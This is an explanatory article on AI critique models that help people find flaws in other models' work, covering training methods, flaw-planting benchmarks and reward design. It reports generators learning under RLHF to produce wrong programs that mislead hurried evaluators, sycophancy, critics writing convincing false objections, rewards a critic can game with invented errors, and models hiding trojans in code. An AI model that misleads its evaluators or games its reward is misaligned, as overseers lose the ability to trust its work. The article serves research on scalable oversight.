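# AI critique models: detecting flaws, explaining them, and the risk of convincing false critiques

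## What a critique model does and why human evaluators need one

A critique model, or critic, is an AI model that writes out what is wrong with another AI model's work, to help a person judge it better than they could alone. The work may be a summary, a program, a proof or a draft scientific paper. OpenAI trained critics for short summaries in 2022 and for program code in 2024. By 2026, AI reviewers had reached scientific publishing. The AI conference AAAI ran one on all 22,977 main-track submissions to its 2026 meeting, according to Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*.

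The generator is the model that produces the work, and an answer is any piece of that work. The critic takes a question and an answer and writes a critique, which may contain several separate objections. A discriminator takes the same question and answer but returns only a verdict, usually a probability that the answer is flawed. The evaluator is the person who has to decide whether the answer is good. One model can act as generator, critic and discriminator. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained their models to do all three, reasoning that the critic should then be able to find any mistake the generator could recognise.

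A two-line Python function, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* use as an illustration, makes a good running example. Someone asks for a function that makes a list of n lists. A correct answer is:

```
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]
```

A flawed answer is:

```
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

The correct version builds a new empty list n times. The flawed one builds a single empty list and repeats a reference to it n times. With n = 3, both print as `[[], [], []]`. The difference shows only when someone modifies an inner list. After `x = n_lists(3)` and `x[0].append(5)`, the correct version holds `[[5], [], []]` and the flawed one holds `[[5], [5], [5]]`.

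### Training on human ratings and its weak point

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard method for turning a raw language model into a useful assistant. People compare or rate several answers to the same request. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, because asking a person about every answer would cost too much. Finally, they adjust the language model through repeated trial and error so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

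Developers want correct answers, but they collect human opinions about correctness and train the generator on a prediction of those opinions. Any mistake that people regularly overlook therefore goes unpenalized. An evaluator who calls `n_lists(3)` and looks at the output will give both versions of the function full marks, and one who likes short code may prefer the broken version. Training then does nothing to discourage the bug and may slightly encourage it.

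Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens under ordinary training, when nobody is trying to make the model deceptive. One small model answered questions about long passages and another wrote programs. People had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program to decide whether the output was correct. After RLHF, they approved the programs 14.3 percentage points more often, though the programs' correctness barely changed. The share of wrong programs that people accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. For wrong answers to the reading questions, it rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another.

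In a pilot for the programming half of the study, evaluators mostly judged a program by writing two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the generator for passing the two simplest tests. The trained model then produced wrong programs that passed every test the evaluators wrote, even though those tests were not used in training. Its wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators relied even more on their tests. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on those it wrote before this training, so laziness does not explain the result. When the researchers rewarded the model for actual correctness instead, its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

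The study used small models and gave evaluators little time. Its programming reward came from the researchers' simulation of hurried human judgement, which matched human verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts matched another's. An evaluator with more time and a debugger would do better. Still, the mechanism doesn't seem specific to that setup. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work it out formally for a different fault, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user already believes. Roughly, if answers that agree with the user earn a higher average reward than other answers before training, then training produces more agreement. The same reasoning gives Wen and colleagues' result when applied to answers that hide their mistakes well, though Shapira and colleagues' experiments concern only sycophancy.

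OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) points out that as models become more accurate, their mistakes become subtler and human raters have more trouble spotting them.

### Confirming a flaw is easier than finding it

Scalable oversight methods use AI to help people judge work they could not reliably judge alone. Leike (2023) motivates them with a graph in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk he gave while working on the problem at OpenAI. As AI progresses, the difficulty of the tasks models take on rises, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate stays roughly flat. He expects plain RLHF to start failing after the two lines cross.

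Critics are among the simplest proposals for getting past the crossing. They rest on the idea that a person who could not find a flaw can often confirm it once someone points it out. To find the bug in `[[]] * n`, an evaluator has to know how Python handles references and think of changing an inner list, but once told about the bug, they can confirm it by running two lines of code. Leike makes the same argument about a whole codebase, where nobody finds all the bugs but anyone competent can check a report that names the line and the input that triggers the bug.

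Computer science has an exact version of this asymmetry. For some problems, a proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a comparably quick way to find one. Most computer scientists believe no such way exists, but this conjecture, that P differs from NP, remains unproved. Saunders and colleagues use one of these problems in their experiments. The task is to set variables to true or false so that every clause in a long formula holds. If an answer is wrong, a critique only has to name one broken clause, such as "g is false, or f is true, or a is true", and the evaluator can confirm the error by looking up three values.

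They then extend the comparison, following earlier work on AI debate. If a model learns by imitating people, people must be able to do the task themselves. If it learns from people's ratings, they need only recognise a good answer, while the model searches for one. Adding a critic reduces the demand on people again. An answer then counts as good if no valid critique of it exists. Let V(q, a, c) mean that a person who reads critique c of answer a to question q can see that the critique is valid. The generator has to find an answer a for which V(q, a, c) is false for every possible c. The critic searches for a c that makes V true, and the person only has to judge V. A further level would add a second critic to attack the first one's critiques.

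The analogy is helpful, but it fails in at least two places. One is the phrase "every possible c". The theory assumes a machine with unlimited computing power, which would find a valid critique if one existed. A real critic searches only for a limited time, so when it finds nothing, the evaluator learns only that this critic found nothing with this much effort.

The other is V itself, which the theory assumes is quick and reliable. Some critiques are as hard to judge as the answer. Leike grants that proving a bug may take a complicated test case, which somebody then has to review, possibly with another assistant. Saunders and colleagues point out that judging a plan to deal with climate change raises hard economic questions, which in turn depend on predictions about the effects of climate change. In an essay on his personal blog, *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike argues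 that evaluation is easier than generation across a wide range of fields, from sport to academic research, but he also lists exceptions. Anyone can scribble their own signature, but telling whether a signature is genuine takes skill. Code that may contain a trojan is also hard to evaluate, because the evaluator can't safely run it, and rewriting it from scratch could be less work than finding the hidden flaw. Even the bug in `n_lists` becomes harder to confirm if nobody may run the function. Whether checking is easy therefore has to be established task by task, and short runnable programs are about as favourable a case as there is.

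### True, trivial and false objections

Suppose a critic returns three objections to the flawed function.

- "This creates multiple references to the same list." This is true and it matters. In McAleese and colleagues' illustration it is the explanation recorded by the person who put the bug there.
- "The function name n_lists is not very descriptive." This is a nitpick: true, perhaps, but too minor to affect whether the answer is acceptable.
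- "When n is 0, the function returns a list containing one empty list instead of an empty list." This is a false critique, made up for illustration. In Python `[[]] * 0` gives `[]`, exactly as it should.

The false critique sounds at least as expert as the true one. It is plausible because programs often break at zero and the expression does contain an empty list inside a list. An evaluator who runs `n_lists(0)` can dismiss it in seconds, but one who only reads the code and half-remembers the rule may well accept it.

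The wording of a critique doesn't show whether it is correct, either. The first objection would be false if the same words were applied to the correct version of the function. Saunders and colleagues list among the limits of their own work that misleading critiques of good answers may look just like good critiques of poor ones. Evaluators can only tell them apart by checking them against the answer.

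Two ratios describe how a critic performs:

- recall = real flaws the critic names ÷ all real flaws in the answer
- precision = objections that are real flaws ÷ all objections the critic makes

The function has one real flaw and the critic identified it, so recall here is 1/1. Precision is 1/3, or 2/3 if the tester counts the name as a flaw. That choice can change a score considerably, and McAleese and colleagues avoid it by asking their raters about nitpicks and invented problems in separate questions. Recall is also difficult to measure, because computing it requires knowing how many flaws there are.

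### Helping an evaluator and correcting one's own work

Critiques are also used for self-correction, in which a model criticises its own answer and then revises it, without anyone needing to read the critique. Saunders and colleagues found that their larger models improved their summaries this way, while the small ones did not. McAleese and colleagues, reviewing the wider literature, note that self-correction has worked more clearly when the model gets extra outside information during correction.

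A critique model's success in self-correction is weak evidence that it will help human evaluators, and vice versa. Self-correction succeeds if the revised answer is better, even if the critique was garbled, but an evaluator must be able to understand and confirm the critique. False critiques also do different harm in the two uses. In self-correction, a false critique leads to a needless rewrite, which may add a new bug. When the reader is an evaluator, it can lead to a wrong rating, which then becomes training data for the next generator. OpenAI reported in 2024 that its trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing problems that the critic had invented.

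### Silence and false alarm

A critic can fail to mention a flaw that the same model detects when used as a discriminator. For example, the discriminator may give `n_lists` a high probability of being flawed while the critic mentions only a problem with the name. An evaluator who sees only the critique will conclude that the code is fine. Recall doesn't distinguish this from a failure to detect the flaw at all, which calls for a more capable model rather than a way to get the existing model to report what it detects. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that its models were better at telling that an answer was flawed than at saying why, and treats narrowing that gap as a research priority.

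Critics can also make the opposite mistake of objecting convincingly to a defect that does not exist, and this problem has become more prominent as critics have improved. Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists rate 2,960 individual criticisms of papers from Nature-family journals. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points had no counterpart in the human reviews, which is a real contribution. But the AI reviewers also made more incorrect points than the best-rated human reviewer of each paper, and they tended to inflate minor issues. In a survey about the AAAI trial described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), respondents valued the thoroughness of the AI reviews but complained of nitpicking and misreadings. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) concludes that the bottleneck is moving from producing criticism to deciding which criticisms hold up when checked against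 the evidence.

Reducing missed flaws can increase false objections, and vice versa. If a critic assigns a confidence to each possible objection and writes down those above a threshold, lowering the threshold leaves fewer real flaws unmentioned but lets more false objections through, and raising it does the reverse. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch the bug, and that models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. Reinforcement learning alone made their critic more cautious, with higher precision and lower recall. At the extreme, a critic that must always object will produce a false critique or a nitpick whenever the answer is perfect. Saunders and colleagues' critic worked under this rule, but a separate discriminator score could be used to decide whether to ask it for a critique.

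A critic has to trade precision against recall only if its skill is fixed. McAleese and colleagues' critic had both higher precision and higher recall on naturally occurring bugs than a version of ChatGPT trained on a similar budget. But they trained it with RLHF, on people's ratings of its critiques, and people can misjudge a critique as easily as they misjudge a program. If raters reward a critic for finding problems but cannot check its more obscure claims, it will learn to write convincing false objections, just as Wen and colleagues' generator learned under the same pressure to write convincing wrong programs.

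## Preparing work with known flaws

Suppose a rater is choosing between two critiques of the flawed `n_lists`, the nitpick about its name and the false critique about n = 0. A rater who hasn't spotted the shared list won't notice that both critiques miss it, and may prefer the false one because it sounds more serious. A note describing the bug makes the choice much easier, because the rater only has to check whether each critique mentions it.

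McAleese and colleagues favor training on answers with recorded flaws because it is hard to verify obscure objections and to see what a critique omits. They add that style sways raters' preferences, and that many ordinary answers contain no severe flaw, so critiques of them teach a critic little. Their raters agreed with each other far more on whether a critique named the recorded bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained an invented problem. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse, even on natural bugs, though GPT-4 rather than people scored that comparison. The researchers suspect that disagreement among raters weakened the training signal, but they did not test this.

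### Four sources of recorded flaws

In 2022 Saunders and colleagues asked labelers to read a passage and write a summary that was clearly wrong but would take a reader a long time to recognise as wrong. The summary might contradict something the passage only implies, or leave out an important detail that is easy to overlook. The labeler then wrote an intended critique identifying the flaw, usually just one per summary. People who see AI critiques may report more flaws because they have found more real ones, or because the critiques have convinced them of false ones. The intended critique helped separate these explanations, because its writer could use it to check whether each person had found the planted flaw. People working without AI help found the planted flaws only 27% of the time. For any other objection, the researchers had only the writer's opinion on whether it was valid.

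A summary that a person writes to mislead may not read much like a model's work. McAleese and colleagues instead kept the model's own answer and changed a small part of it, which they call tampering. A contractor took a real request and the code ChatGPT wrote for it, and added a subtle bug, such as the shared list in `n_lists`. The contractor then described the bug as if they had found it in code review, and tested it on an existing critic, which had to miss the bug in at least one of three attempts. If the critic caught it every time, the contractor came up with a trickier bug.

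The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. They also trained discriminators to tell tampered code from untouched code, to check that the edits left no obvious traces. Small discriminators struggled and larger ones did steadily better, which suggests that spotting the edits took some understanding of the code. Because the rule screens out bugs that the critic finds easily, recall on tampered code is not an estimate of recall on bugs in general.

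Instead of inventing errors, researchers can use natural ones that a person has already caught. McAleese and colleagues built a second test set from code in ordinary ChatGPT training that a rater had marked down with a clear description of the problem. These bugs are realistic, but they were easier to catch and less severe than the inserted ones, since a person had already noticed them.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) gives an idea of how much this selection matters. It tests AI code reviewers on 1,800 tasks based on bugs that people confirmed and fixed, so it doesn't cover bugs that nobody has found yet. The best reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before the code entered the project, but only 64.2% of those that people found afterwards. A test set drawn only from the first group would overstate the reviewer's performance on the second by about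 15 percentage points.

The remaining option is to have a model insert the flaws. Leike told Filan in *24*, a 2023 episode of the AXRP podcast, that this would give "a more honest distribution" of what AI systems would do than having people insert them. The model also states why its version is worse, and a person can verify that reason more easily than they could find the flaw. Filan replied that people might only be confirming that something seems like a problem to them. Leike then withdrew the phrase "ground truth" for these labels, though he still thought developers could become very confident in them.

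Leike's argument is strongest for deliberate sabotage. One of his worries is a model that hides a trojan in its code, which is much like planting a flaw on request. The argument is weaker for unintentional mistakes, because a model usually hasn't identified those as flaws, as it must when it plants one.

It is hard to prepare work whose flaws are difficult to detect, realistic and known with certainty. Saunders and colleagues used synthetic tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers or putting words in alphabetical order, where the errors were the model's own and a short program could check both the answer and the critique with complete certainty. Nobody can write such a program for a summary or a research plan, so a developer who wants difficult flaws and a reliable record of them will probably have to plant them and accept some loss of realism.

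### Planted and natural flaws are not interchangeable

McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their inserted bugs are distributed quite differently from the errors models make naturally. This affected the version of their critic that used reinforcement learning alone, which performed better relative to ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on natural ones. It had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Planted flaws can therefore distort training as well as test scores.

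Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* that making planted flaws look more like natural ones may not be enough to solve this problem. They trained small models on worked solutions to four-digit multiplications and 4×4 Sudokus. In a fifth of the solutions, they inserted wrong steps, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. To test a model, they gave it a solution that broke off just after an error and checked whether it flagged the error. The error was either an inserted one or one made by a copy of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

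On Sudoku, one model recognised 94% of inserted errors but only 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, another recognised 83% of inserted errors and 20% of natural ones, even though the two kinds of error closely resembled each other. When Wu and colleagues drew 10,000 inserted multiplication errors for each of 100 natural ones, at least 95% of the natural errors exactly matched an inserted one. They attribute the gap to context. In their account, a model makes natural errors at points where it mistakes the wrong step for a correct one, while a randomly placed error often lands where the model can recognise the mistake.

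These were very small models checking a continuation of what looked like their own work. In one case the drop was much milder, from 100% to 78%. A large critic reading someone else's program may do better, but a good score on planted flaws can't replace a test on natural ones.

### Two current collections

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets in which experts or tests had confirmed the flaws. The AAAI conference version (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports results for models up to OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, both from spring 2025. The table gives the best score any of these models reached. The detection score (F1) runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model accepts flawed work or rejects correct work. The naming score is the share of flawed items for which a Claude model judged that the tested model had described the same error as the expert.

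| Dataset | Where the flaws come from | Who or what confirmed them | Detection | Naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | GPT-4's own mistakes on medical exam questions | Clinicians and the exam's answer key | 0.94 | 80% |
| CELS | Model-written arguments for both sides of questions in law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban | Two or three specialists per sentence | 0.90–0.94 | 82–87% |
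| Modified TheoremQA | Errors GPT-4 inserted into worked solutions, mostly in mathematics and science | The researchers, by hand | 0.87 | 87% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Misleading solutions to graduate-level science questions, drafted by GPT-4 and mostly revised by experts | 20 specialists, 17 of them with PhDs | 0.80 | 69% |
| Python650 | Bugs GPT-4 inserted into competition programs | Test cases and two programmers per program | 0.98 | not scored |

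Models did worst on GPQA Diamond Plus, where specialists had rewritten most of the flawed solutions to fool non-experts with internet access. The subject matter is also very hard, which may partly explain the result.

Expert confirmation is not fully reliable. The clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each medical question, yet each agreed with the exam's answer key only 51% to 59% of the time. Recchia and colleagues set aside 97 of the 319 questions because neither clinician had chosen the official answer. The programming data has a similar weakness. It includes arguments about whether each program works, and in 323 of 648 cases the annotators found fault with an argument that had reached the right verdict. When models had to say what was wrong with such arguments, the best model matched the expert's description 40% of the time, compared with a human baseline of 26%. Because people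 agreed so little, a model's low score may partly reflect problems with the expert descriptions it was scored against.

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) applies tampering to research plans. The plans are based on papers that leading machine learning conferences selected for talks or special mention. A model extracts the details of each chosen experiment and writes them up as a proposal, and further model calls check the proposal against the paper. A model then plans one methodological flaw, such as tuning a method on the data later used to test it, and edits the flaw into a copy of the proposal. The proposals are about 1,050 words long, and the typical edit changes 2% of the text.

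Automatic checks threw out a pair if the edit wouldn't change the experiment, if a reader would need the original paper to see the flaw, or if the wording gave it away. The researchers also removed pairs that some of their models already solved. That left 1,858 pairs from 981 papers.

A model sees both designs and picks the sounder one. It does this twice, with the order reversed the second time, and gets credit only if it is right both times, so guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer some pairs and scored 79.6% on the rest. A critic normally sees one answer with nothing to compare it to, which proved harder. When Opus 5 rated each design separately, it rated the original higher in 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

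Models miss some points because of errors in the benchmark. Reviewers with graduate training in machine learning checked 210 pairs, and Ebadian and colleagues estimate from those checks that 86% of the benchmark is valid. Among the reviewed pairs that three strong models had all failed, only 66% were valid. In most of the rejected pairs, the reviewer agreed that the edit changed the method but not that it made the experiment clearly worse. Selecting items that models get wrong also tends to select items whose recorded answer is wrong. When a project selects flaws for difficulty, as most of these did in some form, the hardest ones need the most careful checking.

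### What a single recorded flaw leaves out

Most of these methods plant one flaw in one place. The experts working on GPQA Diamond Plus had to make sure that each bad solution had a clear first error, and every edit in Tampered ML changes less than a tenth of the text. McAleese and colleagues note that real bugs can be spread over many lines and hard to locate or explain, but they did not study such cases.

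Some flaws are spread across several parts of the code. For example, one function may return a time in seconds while another, in a different file, treats it as milliseconds. Each function is fine by itself, and changing either one would fix the bug. A contractor editing a short snippet has little chance to create such a bug, and if the record of the flaw points to only one function, a grader may mark down a critic that names the other. Omissions are also hard to record, because there is no line to point to. Critics may well be weaker on spread-out flaws than current scores suggest. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* finds that AI reviewers catch fewer bugs in larger and more varied code changes, though size alone could explain that.

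The record can also be incomplete. The diagram McAleese and colleagues use to explain tampering shows this, apparently by accident. Below `n_lists`, the sample answer has a second function, `reverse_list`, which returns `input_list[:-1:]`. This drops the last element instead of reversing the list. Since the recorded flaw is the shared list, a critic that reported only `reverse_list` would get no credit for recall despite finding a real bug, and a careless grader might count its objection as false.

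Comparing two versions of an answer avoids part of this problem, because an unrecorded flaw in the original is normally present in both. Leike makes this point about the paired answers he uses to compare detecting a flaw with explaining it. To measure false critiques, testers also need answers that they have good reason to believe are sound. If every answer in a test is flawed, a critic that always objects is not penalized. A critic trained only on flawed answers may learn to expect a flaw in every answer. Saunders and colleagues made exactly half the answers correct when they trained models to detect flaws in the synthetic tasks. Confirming that an answer is sound also takes work. The specialists on GPQA Diamond Plus revised or rewrote 45 of the 191 solutions that were supposed to be correct.

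A critic's precision, the share of its objections that are true, also depends on the proportion of sound answers. Suppose a critic names the flaw in 80% of flawed answers, makes one false objection to 10% of sound ones, and makes no other objections. In a test set of 50 flawed and 50 sound answers, it makes 40 true objections and 5 false ones, a precision of 89%. If only 5 answers in 100 are flawed, the same critic makes 4 true objections and on average 9.5 false ones, and its precision falls to about 30%. Three of the five datasets in FindTheFlaws are split evenly between flawed and sound answers, which is convenient for comparing models but probably overstates a critic's precision on answers from a generator that is usually right.

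## Training a critic to name real flaws

A developer who has collected answers with known flaws still has to decide what to reward the critic for. The usual rewards measure things that tend to go with true objections, such as resembling what a person wrote or leading to a better answer, but none directly measures whether an objection is true. A critic can therefore earn each of these rewards with some false objections. The false critique that the flawed `n_lists` mishandles n = 0 is a good test case because it would get full marks under some of these rewards.

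### Imitating human critiques

OpenAI's 2022 critics learned by imitation. Saunders and colleagues gathered over 6,000 questions about more than 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. Each question asked for a summary of one aspect of the text. People wrote examples of several tasks, and a single model learned all of them:

- answering: writing the summary
- detecting: judging, yes or no, whether an answer contains a flaw
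- critiquing: stating a flaw
- judging critiques: deciding, yes or no, whether a critique is valid and helpful
- revising an answer, with or without a critique to work from

Most of these tasks need model output, so the researchers worked in rounds. They first trained a model on human-written summaries alone. People then judged, criticised and revised its summaries. A later model, trained on those examples too, wrote its own critiques, and people judged whether these critiques were valid and helpful.

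Joint training is meant to give the generator and the critic the same knowledge. A separate critic might miss an error because it lacked knowledge the generator had. For flawed answers, Saunders and colleagues also put the verdict ("yes", the answer has a flaw) and the critique in one training text, so that the model learned to write the critique right after the verdict.

Imitation rewards the critic for predicting the words a person wrote, and it treats all words about equally. Suppose the human critique of `n_lists` says the code creates multiple references to the same list. A critic that predicts "copies of" instead of "references to" gets nearly every word right, but its statement is false because separate copies would not share changes. The critic also gets no credit for a real flaw that the labeler didn't mention. In the 2022 study, people found the trained critic's objections helpful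 more often than those of a general instruction-following model built on the same base, but much less often than human critiques.

The model's ability to judge critiques offers a partial remedy. Saunders and colleagues sampled several critiques, kept the one the model rated most likely to be helpful, and had the model use it to revise its answer. Revising with a critique seemed to work better than revising without one, but only when the critique was selected this way, and the results were noisy. Apparently the model wrote good critiques some of the time, and its ratings partly identified them. Reinforcement learning can make good critiques more frequent if the reward distinguishes them from bad ones.

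### Learning from human ratings

For CriticGPT, the 2024 critic for program code, McAleese and colleagues trained on people's ratings of critiques:

1. The critic writes several critiques of each program.
2. Contractors compare four critiques side by side. For tampered programs, one of the four is the bug description written by the contractor who planted the bug. They rate each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it names the recorded bug, whether it misses other severe problems, whether it contains nitpicks or invented problems, and how good it is overall.
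3. A reward model learns to predict the overall rankings.
4. The critic writes new critiques, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring critiques more likely. PPO limits the size of each update so that a single batch of scores can't change the critic too much.

The reported text lengths imply roughly 7,300 tampered programs and 5,700 untouched ones, with about 45,000 model-written critiques in all. That is a small dataset by the standards of language model training.

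The critic is trained only on the overall ranking, so a false objection reduces its reward only if the rater notices the error and lowers the critique's rating. A critique that makes only the n = 0 claim will do badly because it misses the recorded bug, but one that also identifies the shared list may do very well. The instructions told raters to favor accurate and concise critiques, but the bug description doesn't mention n = 0, so the rater has to check that claim unaided. Recorded flaws make the reward more reliable for one objection in the critique and do little for the others. Even this limited improvement matters, since the critics trained without tampered programs did much worse.

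To estimate how much the training helped, McAleese and colleagues trained critics of many sizes, the smallest with about one ten-thousandth of the compute used in GPT-4's pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. They compared each critic with a ChatGPT model of the same size that had only been told to write critiques. Bigger models missed fewer inserted bugs in both groups, but the trained critics missed far fewer than the ChatGPT models at every size. By extending the ChatGPT trend, they estimated that a ChatGPT model would need about 30 times more pre-training compute to match the largest trained critic.

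This figure extrapolates well past the largest model tested and covers only inserted bugs, which CriticGPT had mostly trained on. CriticGPT's advantage on natural bugs was smaller. Still, the figure suggests that a modest amount of critique data can substitute for a large increase in scale, at least on flaws like those in the data.

### Rewarding critiques that lead to better answers

Human ratings are expensive, and raters make mistakes. If a developer knows the correct answer to every training problem, a program can score the critiques instead. The generator reads the critique and revises its answer, and the critic receives a reward if the revised answer is right. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that this signal alone does not produce a satisfactory critic.

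They tried three versions of it on grade-school mathematics problems, using the small model Qwen2.5-3B for both roles and training only the critic:

- The correctness reward is 1 if the revised answer is right and 0 otherwise.
- The improvement reward is the correctness of the revised answer minus that of the original, so repairing a wrong answer earns 1 and spoiling a right one costs 1.
- The repair reward is 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for leaving a right answer right, and 0 whenever the revised answer is wrong.

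The correctness and improvement rewards made the critic too conservative. It turned fewer right answers into wrong ones but didn't get much better at fixing wrong answers. The repair reward made it too aggressive. It fixed more wrong answers but still turned right ones into wrong ones. With each reward, the critic's verdicts improved on either right or wrong answers and got worse on the other kind.

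A little arithmetic helps explain this. Take a critic that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, and suppose the generator gets 66% of problems right without help, as the 3B model did in the main experiments. If the critic objects, a wrong answer gets repaired with probability f and a right one gets spoiled with probability b. Under the correctness reward, objecting to everything beats approving everything only if

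0.34f > 0.66b

so objections must repair wrong answers almost twice as often as they spoil right ones. Under the repair reward, spoiling a right answer forfeits only 0.2, and the condition becomes

0.34f > 0.2 × 0.66b

which holds even if objections repair wrong answers only 40% as often as they spoil right ones. The improvement reward gives the same condition as the correctness reward. It subtracts the correctness of the original answer, which is already settled before the critic writes anything, so the subtraction can't change which critique scores best. Real critics are not this ignorant, but the calculation fits the results. Changing the reward shifted how readily the critic objected and did little to improve its judgment of when to object.

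Xi and colleagues therefore trained detection first. In the first stage, the critic receives a reward of 1 if its verdict on the original answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The second stage uses the correctness reward plus 0.2 times the verdict reward, with a penalty for drifting from the first-stage critic. The table gives results for the 7B version. CTRL is an earlier method that rewards only the revised answer.

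| Test | Answers right, no critic | Answers right, CTRL | Answers right, Critique-RL | Verdicts right, CTRL | Verdicts right, Critique-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 45.7% | 53.9% | 58.4% | 71.4% | 85.2% |
| GSM8K | 75.7% | 81.4% | 87.7% | 83.4% | 90.4% |
| AQuA | 63.4% | 65.0% | 65.8% | 71.7% | 78.1% |

Verdict accuracy improved more than final-answer accuracy, particularly on AQuA, where a much better detector hardly improved the answers. Removing either stage lowered the 3B model's score on MATH, from 48.6% with the full method to 47.6% without the first stage and 45.9% without the second. The drop without the first stage was small, perhaps because the second stage still rewards correct verdicts.

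However, a better revised answer is weak evidence that the critique was true. Suppose a critic falsely objects that `[[]] * n` mishandles n = 0. The generator may well rewrite the code as `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, the usual way to build such a list. This happens to fix the real bug, which is that all n entries are the same list, so the false objection earns the full reward. A vague critique such as "check your reasoning" can also earn it by prompting a second attempt. This matters little for self-correction, but such critiques are no use to an evaluator.

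*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes a stricter reward for open-ended writing. A judge model checks whether the critique targets a real weakness, whether the generator acted on it, and whether the intended aspect of the writing improved. The first check would catch the n = 0 case if the judge is good enough at Python.

### Rewarding a correct verdict

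Rewarding the verdict alone is simpler still, because the developer needs only a label for each answer and no revision. But a critic that guesses is right half the time on a balanced set of sound and flawed answers. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) points out that many critiques therefore earn the reward by reaching a correct verdict through wrong reasoning. It uses the quality of revised answers to estimate which critiques deserved their reward. This makes the reward less noisy but brings back the weakness of judging a critique by the revision.

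The clearest account of the problem is in work on mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic, which they call a verifier, to list the problems in a proof and then give it a score. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a basically sound proof with minor errors or omitted details scores 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or critical gap scores 0. The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. If the experts' score is s and the critic's is s′, the critic earns

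R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

provided its response follows the required format.

This formula does not depend on the problems the critic lists. Suppose step 4 of a proof divides by a quantity that might be zero, which ruins the argument, and the experts score it 0. A critic that invents an error in step 2 and scores the proof 0 earns 1 − |0 − 0| = 1, the maximum. A critic that finds the division by zero but treats it as a minor slip scores the proof 0.5 and earns only 0.5. Training will favor the invented error over the real one. Even a critic that ignores the proof and always answers 0.5 never earns less than 0.5.

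Shao and colleagues added a second judgment, which they call meta-verification: do the listed problems exist, and do they justify the score? Mathematicians rated a set of the critic's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1 on these questions, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict their ratings. The critic's reward then became

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating. The table applies this to the proof with the division by zero. The meta-verification ratings are illustrative.

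| What the critic writes | Its score s′ | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 4 divides by zero, which is fatal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Step 4 divides by zero, a minor slip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Step 2 contains a fatal error (invented) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Because the terms are multiplied, a correct score can't make up for an invented problem. After training with this reward, the average quality of the critic's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores were as accurate as before. So the critic could already give better reasons, or at least could learn to without becoming a better judge of proofs. The score reward had given it no incentive to do so.

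The 0.96 rating came from the meta-verifier, and the critic had just been trained to score well with that same model. Some of the rise could therefore come from analyses that the meta-verifier rates higher but that are no more accurate. The meta-verifier was also trained with a reward of the same form as R_score, so it could receive full reward for a correct rating reached for bad reasons. This is less harmful in the meta-verifier than in the critic, because training uses only the meta-verifier's rating, but it might make the ratings unreliable on unfamiliar analyses.

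### Labelling new proofs without people

As a generator improves, its errors become harder to find and expert labels become more expensive. Shao and colleagues used the critic and meta-verification together to label new proofs automatically:

1. The critic analyses the proof n times independently.
2. For each analysis that reports a problem, the model makes m separate meta-verification assessments. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
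3. The procedure looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least k of them are valid, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no attempt turned up a valid problem, the proof gets the label 1.
5. In the remaining cases the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

Suppose n is 8 and k is 2. Five of the eight analyses find no errors, and three report a fatal error. If meta-verification confirms two of those three, the proof gets the label 0, even though most analyses missed the error.

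This works to the extent that several attempts find more flaws than a single attempt does, and that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding it. The second assumption also motivates giving critics to human evaluators, but here a model does the evaluating. The procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and in the researchers' quality checks its labels agreed well with expert judgment. Its weak point is that if every attempt misses a flaw, the proof gets the label 1 and the next critic loses reward for finding the flaw. An audit should therefore concentrate on proofs the procedure has passed.

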